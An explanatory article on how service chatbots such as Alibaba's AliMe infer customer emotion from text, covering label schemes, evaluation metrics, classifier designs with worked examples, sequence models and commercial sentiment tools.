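# Inferring customer emotion from text in service chatbots and its effects on users

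## What a service chatbot tries to read in a customer's message

A service chatbot is a program that answers a company's customers in text about matters such as orders, refunds and faults. Some companies pair it with software that guesses, from the typed words alone, what emotion the customer is expressing. The guess is usually an emotion label, such as anger, anxiety, gratitude or neutral. The company can use the label to change what happens next in the chat or to judge the chat afterward.

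Suppose a customer writes, "My refund was due on the 3rd. It is now the 21st. Does anyone there actually read these?" If the software labels this message as anger, the chatbot can open with a comforting line or two that acknowledges the long wait. Without that label, it would probably look up the refund rules and paste them in. Engineers at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, built this feature into their shopping assistant, AliMe. Song, Wang and colleagues explain in *Emotion Analysis Technology* that service experts prepare the comforting replies in advance, some for an emotion alone and some for an emotion paired with a common topic such as slow delivery.

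The label can also trigger a handover to a person. On Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, monitoring software passes a chat from the chatbot to a member of staff when the customer shows frustration or dissatisfaction. Wang, Zhu and colleagues call this an emotional escalation in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026).

Once someone has taken over the refund complaint, software can monitor that person's messages too. Song and colleagues trained a model to flag staff messages that show a poor attitude, using inputs that include the emotion labels of both the customer and the staff member. Emotion labels also help estimate satisfaction after a chat ends, since most customers never give a rating. Only 17% of chats in Wang and colleagues' data from August 2024 received one. AliMe's engineers therefore estimate satisfaction from the last four sentences of a chat, the emotions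 in them and the source of the chatbot's answers. They use the last sentences because the end of a chat reflects overall satisfaction better than the rest. The estimate rises if the refund customer signs off with thanks.

### Emotion, sentiment and the words on the screen

Sentiment measures how positive or negative a text is, which makes it coarser than emotion. The refund complaint and "I think someone has used my card" are both negative, so a company that sees only their sentiment cannot tell that one customer is angry and the other frightened. In *EmoTwiCS*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2023) trace the rise of sentiment analysis to the early 2000s, when researchers sorted online text into positive, negative and neutral, and describe the interest in finer emotions as recent.

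Neither measure directly captures what the customer feels. The refund complaint contains no emotion word; a reader infers the anger from two dates and a pointed question. The customer might be furious, or just tired, or might have made the wording harsher on purpose. Yom-Tov, Ashtar and colleagues (2018) note in *Customer Sentiment in Web-Based Service Interactions* that some customers express negative emotion because they believe it will get them a better result or faster service. Other customers write politely while upset. An emotion label is therefore a guess about what the words express, and inferring the customer's state of mind from it requires separate evidence. Researchers can get some of this evidence from self-report, the writer's own statement of what they felt. Self-reports often differ from the label that an annotator (a person who reads the message and records its apparent emotion)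 would choose.

The choice of labels also affects which emotions a chatbot can identify. The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed six basic emotions: joy, surprise, anger, fear, disgust and sadness. Robert Plutchik added anticipation and trust. GoEmotions, a widely used scheme from 2020, has 27 emotions plus neutral. Customer-service researchers tend to build their own lists. *Classifying Emotions in Customer Support Dialogues in Social Media* (Herzig, Feigenblat and colleagues, 2016) uses nine labels for support conversations on Twitter. AliMe uses seven. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) cuts an earlier list of 16 to 11 for EmoWOZ-CS, a collection of customer-service chats, and keeps neutral as a separate category.

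| Where | Labels |
|---|---|
| Twitter support, 2016 | confusion, frustration, anger, sadness, happiness, hopefulness, disappointment, gratitude, politeness |
| AliMe, 2021 | fear, abuse, disappointment, grievance, anxiety, anger, gratitude |
| EmoWOZ-CS, 2025 | admiration, anger, annoyance, confusion, desire, disappointment, fear, gratitude, joy, relief, "emotion label not found" |

None of these lists include Ekman's surprise or disgust, but all of them include gratitude, which he left out. Some entries are not strictly emotions. Abuse and politeness describe conduct, and Labat and colleagues note that psychologists usually class desire as a motivational state and confusion as a cognitive one. The refund complaint could correctly be labelled frustration under the Twitter list, grievance under AliMe's and annoyance under EmoWOZ-CS's.

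Numerical scales avoid some of this trouble. The three usual ones are valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is; arousal, which is how worked up the person seems; and dominance, which is how far they seem in control of the situation. Annotators for both *EmoTwiCS* and EmoWOZ-CS scored each from 1 to 5. The refund complaint might get 2 for valence, 4 for arousal and 4 for dominance. The message about the card might get the same valence and arousal but a 2 for dominance, since its writer sounds less in control.

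### From words to a label, and how to score the guess

Computers work with numbers, so many systems first turn each word into a word embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways. The embedding for "refund" is closer to the one for "reimbursement" than to the one for "parcel". A classifier is a model that takes the text and returns a probability for each label. For the refund complaint, it might return 0.58 for anger, 0.22 for anxiety and small values for the other labels.

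The company then has to choose a threshold, the probability above which the system acts on a label. *An Emotional Comfort Framework for Improving User Satisfaction in E-Commerce Customer Service* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2021) set it at 0.625 for AliMe. The refund complaint, with its probability of 0.58, would therefore get no comforting reply. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would change that, but more customers who were not angry would also get comforting replies.

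Precision and recall measure that trade-off. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are true cases, and recall is the share of true cases that the system flags. In *Emotion Detection in Email Customer Care*, an early study of customer emails at the American telephone company AT&T, Gupta, Gilbert and Di Fabbrizio (2010) tried a simple rule that counted warning signs in an email, such as an insult, a threat to leave or a mention of a lawsuit. When they flagged every email with at least two kinds of sign, they caught most of the emotional emails (recall 0.81), but nearly half of the flags were false alarms (precision 0.53). When they required four kinds, precision rose to 0.93 and recall fell to 0.41.

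Plain accuracy hides all this. About 13% of the AT&T test emails were emotional, so a program that never flags anything is right 87% of the time, and its recall is zero. Researchers prefer the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If either precision or recall is close to zero, F1 is too. The AT&T rule with a minimum of three signs had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.63, which gives an F1 of 0.68.

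When a model predicts several labels, each has its own F1, and there are two common ways to combine them. Macro-F1 averages the scores so that rare labels count as much as common ones. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions before calculating a score, so common labels count more. The two results can differ, and a vendor who quotes only one may have chosen the higher. Herzig and colleagues' best model for customer messages scored 0.79 on gratitude and 0.67 on frustration, but only 0.26 on hopefulness, which appeared in 30 of 1,056 messages. Its macro-F1 was 0.52 and its micro-F1 was 0.60.

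### How often customers show emotion

By most counts, customers seldom express emotion in their messages to service chatbots. Song and colleagues found it in only about 5% of the questions that users put to AliMe. But Li, Qiu and colleagues (2018) reported in *AliMe Assist* that the assistant handled millions of questions a day, and 5% of each million is 50,000 questions.

The share of emotional messages is higher in other settings. Emotional emails made up 12 to 13% of the AT&T sample. In a pilot sample of 200 messages from live web chats, Yom-Tov and colleagues found no emotion in about 70%. In EmoWOZ-CS, annotators marked 49.4% of customer messages as neutral. The most common other labels were desire (18.5%) and gratitude (14.5%), while annoyance (7.6%) and anger (7.2%) were less common. A message could have more than one label.

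These numbers differ partly because the researchers counted different things. AliMe has no label for desire, so "I'd like my money back" could count as desire in EmoWOZ-CS and as no emotion in AliMe. The AT&T team called an email emotional only if the grievance was severe. EmoWOZ-CS also probably has more anger than ordinary service would, because its customers were volunteers playing a role and the human operators posing as the chatbot had instructions to steer a third of the conversations towards a bad ending. The AliMe figure is the best guide of the four for a working service chatbot, though it comes from one company and one kind of shopping.

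Emotional messages are rare, which makes them harder to detect reliably than a classifier's scores on a balanced test suggest. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 messages carry emotion, and a classifier catches 40 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 950, or about 48 messages. Its recall is a respectable 0.80, but more than half of the messages it flags express no emotion.

### From angry emails to LLM agents

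The AT&T researchers wanted to find customers who were about to leave, so that specialised staff could answer them. They listed eight kinds of phrase that such customers use, several of which express no obvious emotion. Customers write "long time customer", for example, to argue that they deserved better, though the phrase itself sounds positive. Adding lists of these eight kinds of phrase to a classifier that had used only words and short word sequences raised its F1 from 0.52 to 0.72.

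Unlike emails, some live chats came with a satisfaction rating that researchers could use. In *Mining the Minds of Customers from Online Chat Logs* (2015), the sentiment of the text predicted satisfaction better than the length of the chat or the time of day. A year later, Herzig and colleagues at IBM and the Technion in Israel studied separate emotions in Twitter conversations. They found that earlier turns in a conversation help to label the emotion in the current one. They also trained a model to predict whether staff would respond with an apology, empathy, gratitude or cheerfulness. Their stated aim was software that could imitate this choice.

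Yom-Tov and colleagues measured sentiment with CustSent, a tool that adds up scores from word lists they adapted to customer service. "Promises" counts as negative, because customers write things like "I'm tired of your promises". "Like" scores zero unless a negation comes before it, and "hello???" scores minus two. They ran the tool on 677,936 chats with staff at a telecommunications company. On average, customers began negative and ended positive, and their sentiment improved more when they later reported that the company had solved their problem. CustSent's precision on negative messages was 0.72 and its recall was only 0.24, so it missed about three quarters of them. The researchers accepted this because they wanted few false alarms in live use. LivePerson, a chat-software company that took part in the study, added the tool to its platform.

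In all this work, customers were mostly writing to people. Alibaba's AliMe chatbot labeled the emotions in messages meant for a chatbot, and on 31 October 2020 Alibaba began sending comforting replies to those messages. AliMe selected each reply from prepared text, partly because the engineers judged that models that generate replies could not keep up with the traffic.

Large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and can classify or write text when instructed, have since taken on more of the conversation. In the Taobao experiment that Wang and colleagues analysed, an LLM system handled whole chats about standard problems and carried out the steps to resolve them. A member of staff supervised each chat, and software monitored it for technical failures and customer frustration. Fewer than a tenth of all chats were eligible for the system. The experiment ran in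 August 2024 with 647 workers, and Alibaba extended the system to all workers the day after the experiment ended.

### What customer-service platforms offer in 2026

A company without Alibaba's engineers can buy similar tools. The features that the large platforms describe mostly detect sentiment, even where the platforms advertise insight into emotions. Much of this information goes to staff and managers rather than into the chatbot's next reply.

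Zendesk sorts support requests by sentiment into five levels, from Very Positive to Very Negative. It bases its first prediction on the opening message, rates its confidence as high, medium or low, and adds tags that businesses can use to trigger automatic actions. Businesses may not turn it on for every channel. For example, *Sentiment*, by the software company GitLab, lists settings for the company's Zendesk test environment that cover email and web forms but no messaging channel.

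Microsoft sells several tools that gauge customer sentiment. One, described in *Analyze real-time customer sentiment*, shows staff and supervisors how a customer is responding during a conversation, and Microsoft warns buyers not to base employment decisions on it. Another marks an incoming email as Negative before anyone answers, which Microsoft says lets staff adopt a calmer tone from the first reply. Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Customer Service* (2026) announced sentiment icons for cases across email, chat and voice, with general release on 30 April 2026. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building chatbots, is the most relevant here because it scores customers' conversations with the chatbot itself. Microsoft presents that score as a way to find and investigate sessions that went badly, and set its release for 31 March 2026 in a notice that itelio reposted.

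ServiceNow's business software rates emails and cases as positive, negative or neutral, and the company's *Sentiment Analysis* suggests that staff use the rating to decide what to handle first. A newer version, described in *Analyze sentiments in Now Assist for Customer Service Management (CSM)*, also gives the reasoning behind the rating and shows a trend. Salesforce advertises AI sentiment analysis alongside Agentforce on a webinar page that gives little idea of how the feature works.

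Google Cloud's Agent Assist software reports a score for how negative or positive a message is and a magnitude for how strong the emotion is. In Google Cloud's *Analyze message sentiment*, the example "I'm not happy" gets a score of −0.9 and a magnitude of 0.9. These numbers don't show whether the customer is angry, anxious or disappointed.

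## How word embeddings turn one message into an emotion label

The emotion classifier that Alibaba added to AliMe in October 2020 is old by 2026 standards, and most of it is simple enough to work through by hand. It took one customer question at a time and returned a probability for each of AliMe's seven emotions and for "other". Song and colleagues built it from other researchers' published methods. Pooling summarises all the words in the message, convolution filters score short phrases, and label embeddings compare each word with the names of the emotions. A logistic regression then combines the results.

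### Adjusting embeddings for emotion

All of these methods start from word embeddings, but general-purpose embeddings can place words with opposite emotional meanings close together. Embedding software learns a word's numbers from the words that tend to appear around it, and people use "good" and "bad" in the same kinds of sentence. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) found that "good" was the closest word to "bad" in embeddings trained on 100 billion words of Google News.

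Kim then let the embeddings change while a classifier learned to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Afterwards the closest word to "bad" was "terrible". Exclamation marks, which had started with random numbers, ended up near "lush" and "beautiful". That suits film reviews, but a customer who ends a message about a refund with three exclamation marks is probably unhappy. A company therefore needs to adjust its embeddings on its own customers' messages. AliMe's engineers, Li and colleagues, did this for an earlier model that sorted questions by purpose, such as refunds or returns. They represented each word with 300 numbers and adjusted those numbers during training.

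### Pooling the words

Messages vary in length, but a classifier needs a fixed number of inputs. Pooling solves this by squeezing all the embeddings in a message into one list. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Baseline Needs More Love*, tested several ways of doing this under the name SWEM, short for simple word-embedding-based models. AliMe used two of them, the average and the maximum. For a message of *n* words with embeddings *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the average is

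*a* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n*

and the maximum takes the largest value in each position *j* of the embeddings:

*m*ⱼ = max(*v*₁ⱼ, *v*₂ⱼ, …, *v*ₙⱼ)

Suppose a customer writes "refund still missing", and suppose that each embedding has only two numbers. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| still | 0.4 | −0.2 |
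| missing | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The 0.9 in the maximum comes from "missing" and the 0.1 from "refund". The average gives every word equal weight, so one strong word has little effect on it in a long message. The maximum keeps that word's number in any position where it is the highest, but discards low values such as the −0.5 for "missing". AliMe used the average followed by the maximum, which gives (0.5, −0.2, 0.9, 0.1) for this message.

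The next step is to turn those four numbers into a score. Logistic regression multiplies each number by a weight and adds a constant *b*:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *b*

The weights and the constant come from training. Suppose that for anxiety the weights are (1, −1, 0.5, 1) and the constant is −0.5. The score is then 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.75. If the only choice is between anxiety and no anxiety, this formula converts the score into a probability:

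*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*))

A score of 0.75 gives a probability of 0.68. That is above AliMe's threshold of 0.625, so the customer would get a comforting reply. If the customer had written only "refund still", the same weights would give a score of 0.15 and a probability of 0.54, and the chatbot would answer without comforting the customer.

### What pooling loses

Averages and maximums don't depend on word order. "You did refund me, not charge me" and "You did charge me, not refund me" contain the same words, so pooling produces the same numbers for both. The first customer may be grateful and the second is probably furious, but a classifier that uses pooling alone has to give both messages the same label.

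Shen and colleagues measured how much word order matters by scrambling the words in every training text and then testing the model on normal text. They used an LSTM, a model that reads words in sequence and can therefore use their order. Scrambling barely changed the model's accuracy at sorting questions by topic, which was 72.8% before and 72.9% after. Its accuracy at sorting business reviews into positive and negative fell from 95.1% to 93.5%, or about a third more mistakes. After training on scrambled text, the model misclassified one review that contained "just okay, not great" along with "friendly" and "nice".

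Pooling may work less well on AliMe's messages than on those reviews. The messages are usually very short, and Shen and colleagues found pooling less effective on short sentences than on long documents. On one set of sentences from film reviews, joined average and maximum pooling reached 84.3% accuracy, against 88.1% for Kim's convolution filters. AliMe's messages are also mostly in Chinese, and Shen and colleagues concluded that local word order matters more in Chinese than in English. In their test on Chinese news, the same joined pooling reached 91.3%, against 96.2% for a version that first averaged the words within short windows. The text was in Pinyin, which spells Chinese in Roman letters, so the result may not fully apply to messages in Chinese characters.

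Song and colleagues chose the plain version although they knew of the windowed one. The only reason they gave was that it suited the overall design, presumably because the convolution filters already handled phrases.

### How convolution filters recover phrases

A convolution filter is a set of weights that slides along the message and gives a score to every run of *h* neighbouring words. At position *i* the score is

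*c*ᵢ = *f*(*w* · [*v*ᵢ, …, *v*ᵢ₊ₕ₋₁] + *b*)

The square brackets join the embeddings of the *h* words end to end, and the dot multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. The function *f* is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The classifier then pools each filter's scores, for example by keeping only the highest, so that every filter contributes the same number of features however long the message is.

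The filter has separate weights for each slot in the window, so a word can score highly in one slot but not in another. For example, if a two-word filter has weights (5, 5) for the second slot and the embedding of "refund" is (0.2, 0.1), then "refund" in that slot adds 5 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 to the filter's score. In this example, "not" also adds 2 in the first slot, "charge" subtracts 0.5 in the second, every other combination of word and slot adds nothing, and the constant *b* is −2.

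The message "You did charge me, not refund me" contains the pair "not refund", which scores 2 + 1.5 − 2 = 1.5. In "You did refund me, not charge me", the best pairs, "did refund" and "not charge", each score −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The two messages were identical after pooling, but this filter gives 1.5 for the first and 0 for the second. A positive weight on the filter in the final step would raise the probability of anger for the customer who was charged.

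AliMe used windows of two, three and four words, with 16 filters for each size, or 48 in all. Training sets the filters' weights, and researchers have to work out afterwards which phrases each filter detects. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) did this for models that were trained on reviews and had the same window sizes as AliMe. The highest-scoring phrase for one filter was "poorly designed junk", at 7.31, of which "poorly" contributed 5.47.

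Jacovi and colleagues found that a single filter often detects several unrelated kinds of phrase, and that many filters also give low scores to negated versions of the phrases they detect. Much of the filters' output was noise. In a model for film reviews, accuracy rose slightly when the researchers discarded about 44% of the pooled scores, all of them low for their filter. By combining words that people never write together, they also got scores well above those of any real phrase. A customer's typing errors or unusual wording might occasionally have the same effect.

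The filters recover only part of the word order. In "I am not, whatever your colleague wrote, angry", four words separate "not" from "angry", so no four-word window contains both. The classifier also keeps only each filter's highest score, which discards the phrase's position in the message. A message that moves from anger to satisfaction can therefore look much like one that moves from satisfaction to anger.

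### Comparing words with the names of emotions

Pooling and convolution use the emotion labels only at the last step, when the model learns its final weights. *Joint Embedding of Words and Labels for Text Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced LEAM, a method that uses the labels earlier. LEAM gives every label an embedding of the same length as the word embeddings. The label "anxiety" can start with the embedding of the word "anxiety", which training then adjusts.

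The method measures how well word *i* fits label *k* by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With *e*ₖ for the label's embedding and vertical bars for length, the formula is

*g*ₖᵢ = (*e*ₖ · *v*ᵢ) / (|*e*ₖ| |*v*ᵢ|)

LEAM then takes a word's neighbours into account. It collects the similarities for the *r* words on either side of word *i* in a block *G*ᵢ, multiplies them by trained weights *W*, adds a constant for each label, and keeps the result for the label that fits best:

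*m*ᵢ = max over labels of ReLU(*G*ᵢ*W* + *b*)

It converts these values into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the word embeddings:

β*ᵢ* = exp(*m*ᵢ) / (exp(*m*₁) + … + exp(*m*ₙ))

*y* = β₁*v*₁ + … + βₙ*v*ₙ

This example uses the message "refund still missing" and a single label, anxiety, with the embedding (0.8, −0.6), and omits the step with the neighbours. The words' similarities to the label are 0.45 for "refund", 0.98 for "still" and 0.99 for "missing". These give weights of about 0.23, 0.39 and 0.39, and a weighted average of (0.55, −0.25). The plain average was (0.5, −0.2), so the weighting moves the result slightly away from "refund", which calm customers also use.

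In the original tests, LEAM did best on tasks where the labels had informative names. It sorted Yahoo questions into topics such as "Business & Finance" with 77.4% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for pooling. It came third among the methods tested on classifying business reviews as positive or negative, where the labels had no such names. AliMe's labels do have names, which should have helped. But customers often show anxiety without using any word close to "anxiety", which may limit the benefit.

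### Combining the features

The classifier joins the pooled, convolution and label-based features into one list and applies logistic regression to it. Song and colleagues do not give the size of their embeddings. If they used 300 numbers per word, as the earlier AliMe model did, the list would have about a thousand entries, with 600 from pooling, 300 from LEAM and the rest from the filters.

With eight classes, each class has its own weights and its own score, and the usual way to turn the scores into probabilities is the softmax formula:

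*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*₈))

The eight probabilities add up to 1, so a class's probability depends on the other classes' scores as well as its own. Anxiety's score of 0.75 gave a probability of 0.68 when the only alternative was no anxiety. If the seven other classes each score zero, the same score gives a probability of 0.23, and anxiety would need a score of about 2.46 to reach the threshold of 0.625.

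A high threshold filters out ambiguous messages as well as neutral ones. If a message gets 0.45 for anger and 0.45 for grievance, the classifier estimates a 90% probability that the customer is upset, but neither label reaches the 0.625 threshold. A company that cared more about noticing upset customers than about naming the emotion could add the probabilities of the negative classes before applying the threshold.

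### How Alibaba collected the training data

Only about 5% of AliMe's questions carried emotion, so finding 10,000 emotional ones by reading at random would have meant reading about 200,000. Song and colleagues instead compiled a dictionary of emotional words from experience and used it to pull out questions that looked emotional. Crowd workers then checked and corrected the labels the dictionary suggested.

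Three annotators labelled each question with one of the seven emotions or "no emotion". If at least two agreed, the question kept that label. If all three chose differently, the team deleted the question. This left 46,000 questions in eight classes.

This saved a lot of work, but it also limited what the classifier could learn. The dictionary finds emotional words, so it would probably miss a complaint without any, like the one about the refund that was due on the 3rd, and the classifier would have few such examples to learn from. Deleting the questions the annotators disagreed on also removed the most ambiguous cases from training, although customers kept sending them. The annotators may also have favoured the label the dictionary suggested, which would make their agreement look stronger than it was.

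Each training example was a single question, so the classifier could not learn how a customer's mood changes during a chat. *A benchmark for joint dialogue satisfaction, emotion recognition, and emotion state transition* (2026) describes a later Chinese dataset that labels the emotion in every customer message and records changes from one emotion to another.

### How well the classifier did

Song and colleagues compared the combined classifier with versions that used only one kind of feature. They call the overall result precision.

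| Emotion | Pooling only | Convolution only | LEAM only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.688 | 0.680 | 0.652 | 0.701 |
| Grievance | 0.821 | 0.840 | 0.812 | 0.847 |
| Disappointment | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.920 |
| Abuse | 0.925 | 0.940 | 0.889 | 0.945 |
| Anxiety | 0.949 | 0.921 | 0.911 | 0.953 |
| Anger | 0.948 | 0.930 | 0.932 | 0.955 |
| Gratitude | 0.987 | 0.955 | 0.952 | 0.997 |
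| Total | 0.891 | 0.881 | 0.865 | 0.903 |

The combined version had the best total, but its lead over pooling alone was small. It got about ten of every 100 flags wrong, compared with about eleven for pooling. Pooling alone was ahead by 0.001 on disappointment. Song and colleagues don't give the size of the test set or a margin of error, so some of the smaller gaps could be chance. The ranking held up on a second task, in which they used the same design and 98,000 labelled questions to sort questions into 35 topics. The combined version again came first with 0.817, followed by pooling with 0.809, convolution with 0.801 and LEAM with 0.793.

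Pooling beat convolution, which is a little surprising given how much word order mattered in the reviews Shen and colleagues used. The training data may explain this. If a dictionary selects the questions, most of them contain a word that reveals the emotion, and pooling is good at picking up single words. Convolution did better on abuse and grievance, perhaps because those depend more on phrasing.

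Fear was by far the hardest emotion for the classifier to identify. About three in ten messages it labelled as fear expressed something else, compared with three in a thousand for gratitude. People often express gratitude with a few stock words. Fear is easy to confuse with anxiety in writing, and the classifier may have had few examples of it to learn from.

The total of 0.903 is the plain average of the seven emotions' scores, so fear counts as much as anger even if far fewer customers were afraid. The share of correct flags across all messages could be higher or lower, depending on which emotions were common. It also depends on how many test messages were neutral, since precision drops when emotion is rare.

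Song and colleagues considered a score of 0.903 good enough for live service. They did not report the classifier's recall, so the published scores don't show how many upset customers AliMe missed.

### Why speed ruled out generated replies

Software that could write its own emotional replies already existed in 2020, but Song and colleagues used prepared ones because of AliMe's heavy traffic.

Classifying a message is much quicker than writing one. Pooling, convolution filters and LEAM can process all the words of a message at the same time, whereas an LSTM has to finish one word before it starts the next. In tests with the same topic data, 1,000 rounds of training took 63 seconds for pooling, 65 for LEAM, 171 for a convolution model and 598 for an LSTM. In 2017, Li and colleagues chose speed over accuracy for the AliMe model that sorted questions by purpose. They used a single convolution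 layer, which could handle about 200 questions a second, but acknowledged that a sequence model or extra layers would have been more accurate.

Generating a reply is slower still, because each new word depends on the words before it. *AliMe Chat* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes an AliMe engine for small talk that generated replies this way. At every step it kept the ten most promising unfinished replies and extended each by a word. It generated a reply only when it could not find a good enough existing one, and even so it peaked at 42 questions a second on five modest servers.

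AliMe's total traffic was close to that limit on an ordinary day. *An Online Question Answering System based on Sub-graph Searching* (Song, 2021) reports 95.4 million questions in the log for April 2020, an average of about 37 a second, and busy hours would have been well above that. Alibaba also switched on the comforting replies less than two weeks before its 11 November sale, the biggest of the year.

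The classifier had to run on every message, so speed is a convincing reason for keeping it simple, but it is less convincing as the only reason for avoiding generated replies. With emotion in 5% of questions, AliMe needed fewer than two comforting replies a second at the April average. The 2017 servers could in theory have handled even ten times that rate. Alibaba was also willing to use generated text elsewhere. Song and colleagues describe a model that wrote emotional replies for AliMe's casual chat.

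Quality was probably part of the decision. The company's experts judged only 72% of that model's replies satisfactory. Qiu and colleagues had also found generated answers hard to control, and they set up their engine to prefer existing answers even though generating more often would have scored slightly better. A strange reply that does little harm in casual chat could make a complaint worse when the customer has waited weeks for a refund.

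## How sequence models and language models use the whole conversation

A customer who types "fine, thanks" may be pleased or may have given up. The reply probably expresses gratitude if the chatbot has just written "Your refund is on its way", but after "I can't help with that", the customer is more likely to be annoyed and about to leave. AliMe's 2020 classifier processed one question at a time, so it would have given the reply the same label in both cases.

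To tell a customer's emotions apart, a model has to use the earlier turns as well as the current message. Sequence models read the chat in order and update a running summary as they go. LLMs keep the whole chat available and use the parts relevant to the current word.

### How a GRU carries a chat forward

A gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a sequence model from 2014. Its running summary is a list of numbers, the hidden state *h*, which it revises each time it reads a new item. The items can be the words of a message or the messages of a chat. At step *t* the GRU takes the new item *x*ₜ and the previous state *h*ₜ₋₁ and first works out two gates:

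*z*ₜ = σ(*W*₁*x*ₜ + *U*₁*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₁)

*r*ₜ = σ(*W*₂*x*ₜ + *U*₂*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₂)

Here σ is the formula that logistic regression uses to turn a score into a number between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights *W*, *U* and *b*. The first gate, *z*, is the update gate and the second, *r*, is the reset gate. The GRU then proposes a new state, the candidate:

*h̃*ₜ = tanh(*W*₃*x*ₜ + *U*₃(*r*ₜ ∘ *h*ₜ₋₁) + *b*₃)

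The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and ∘ multiplies matching numbers. When the reset gate is close to 0, the old state drops out of the candidate. The unit then behaves as if it were reading the first item of the sequence, as *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (2014) explains. The last step blends the old state with the candidate:

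*h*ₜ = (1 − *z*ₜ) ∘ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ ∘ *h̃*ₜ

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares the update gate to a valve that mixes hot and cold water.

This toy example uses invented numbers. The state is a single number that starts at 0 and is positive if the customer seems pleased and negative if not. Each message has a tone from −1 to 1 and a "news" value of 1 if it contains something new and 0 if it doesn't. The update gate is σ(4 × news − 2), the reset gate is σ(2 − 4 × news), and the candidate is tanh(tone + reset gate × old state). "Fine, thanks" has a tone of 0.5 and a news value of 0. The other messages all have a news value of 1 and a tone of 1 or −1.

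| Message | Update gate | Reset gate | Candidate | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First chat** | | | | |
| "My refund is still missing" | 0.88 | 0.12 | −0.76 | −0.67 |
| "It's on its way" | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| "Fine, thanks" | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| **Second chat** | | | | |
| "My refund is still missing" | 0.88 | 0.12 | −0.76 | −0.67 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.88 | 0.12 | −0.79 | −0.78 |
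| "Fine, thanks" | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.18 | −0.71 |

Both chats end with "Fine, thanks", but the final state is 0.58 in the first and −0.71 in the second. The message adds no new information, so the update gate stays low and the GRU keeps most of the old state. A classifier that uses the final state can therefore label the message as gratitude in the first chat and annoyance in the second. A real GRU's state has many more numbers, and nobody assigns them meanings in advance.

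The LSTM, an older design, keeps a separate memory *c* alongside the hidden state. It has three gates, which *A comparison of LSTM and GRU networks for learning symbolic sequences* (2021) lists as forget (*f*), input (*i*) and output (*o*):

*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ ∘ *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ ∘ *c̃*ₜ

*h*ₜ = *o*ₜ ∘ tanh(*c*ₜ)

A GRU must discard as much of its old state as it takes from the new candidate. An LSTM's forget and input gates are independent, so it can keep all of its memory and still add to it. Its output gate can also hold back part of the memory until a later step. The simpler GRU often performs about as well and runs faster, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Alibaba's engineers found the same when they built their model for checking staff messages, and used GRUs in all their experiments with it.

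### Microsoft's detector for Ruuh

A sequence model can use earlier turns only if its designers include them in its input. Microsoft's team in India learned this with Ruuh, a companion chatbot on Facebook Messenger. Ruuh had talked with more than 2 million people by the time Damani, Raviprakash and colleagues described it in *Ruuh* (2018). The team wanted the chatbot to adjust its replies to the user's emotion, so they needed a detector for happy, sad and angry messages.

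Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2017), in *A Sentiment-and-Semantics-Based Approach for Emotion Detection in Textual Conversations*, combined two kinds of word embedding in their detector because each kind gave misleading similarities for some words. General-purpose embeddings gave "happy" and "sad" a similarity of 0.59, although the words are opposites. Sentiment-based embeddings gave that pair −0.42, but gave "best" and "great" only 0.15. The detector processed each message with two LSTMs, one for each kind of embedding, then joined their final states and passed them to a small network that returned probabilities for four classes: happy, sad, angry and other.

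They tested it on 2,226 three-turn conversations from Twitter, 86% of them in the "other" class. The combined model's F1, averaged over the three emotions, was 0.71, compared with 0.64 for an LSTM that used either kind of embedding alone. For anger it had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.63.

The judges who labelled the test conversations saw all three turns, but the model received only the last one. In one conversation, a user announces that they have won an internship, a friend congratulates them, and the user replies, "I started crying". The judges labelled this as happy, but every model the team tried labelled it as sad. The team did use conversations to collect training data. For example, they noticed that people often answer angry tweets with "There, there", so they looked for more angry messages among the tweets that had received that reply. Two of the detector's designers later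 helped to create EmoContext, a 2019 public benchmark that required models to use the two previous turns.

### Alibaba's satisfaction estimator

Alibaba's satisfaction estimator uses the last four messages a customer sends. Song and colleagues stacked two sequence layers. The first turns the words of each message into one list of numbers, and the second processes the four lists in order. The engineers also added pooled embeddings of the final message to give it extra weight.

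The estimator's other inputs, the emotion labels and answer sources, also have to become numbers. The engineers gave each emotion an embedding that the estimator learned during training, so that emotions with similar effects on satisfaction could end up with similar numbers. If each label were instead a row of zeros with a single 1, anger would be as far from abuse as from gratitude. The more than 50 answer sources also got learned embeddings. An answer's source gives some indication of the customer's problem, and customers with a complaint are more often dissatisfied than those with a simple query.

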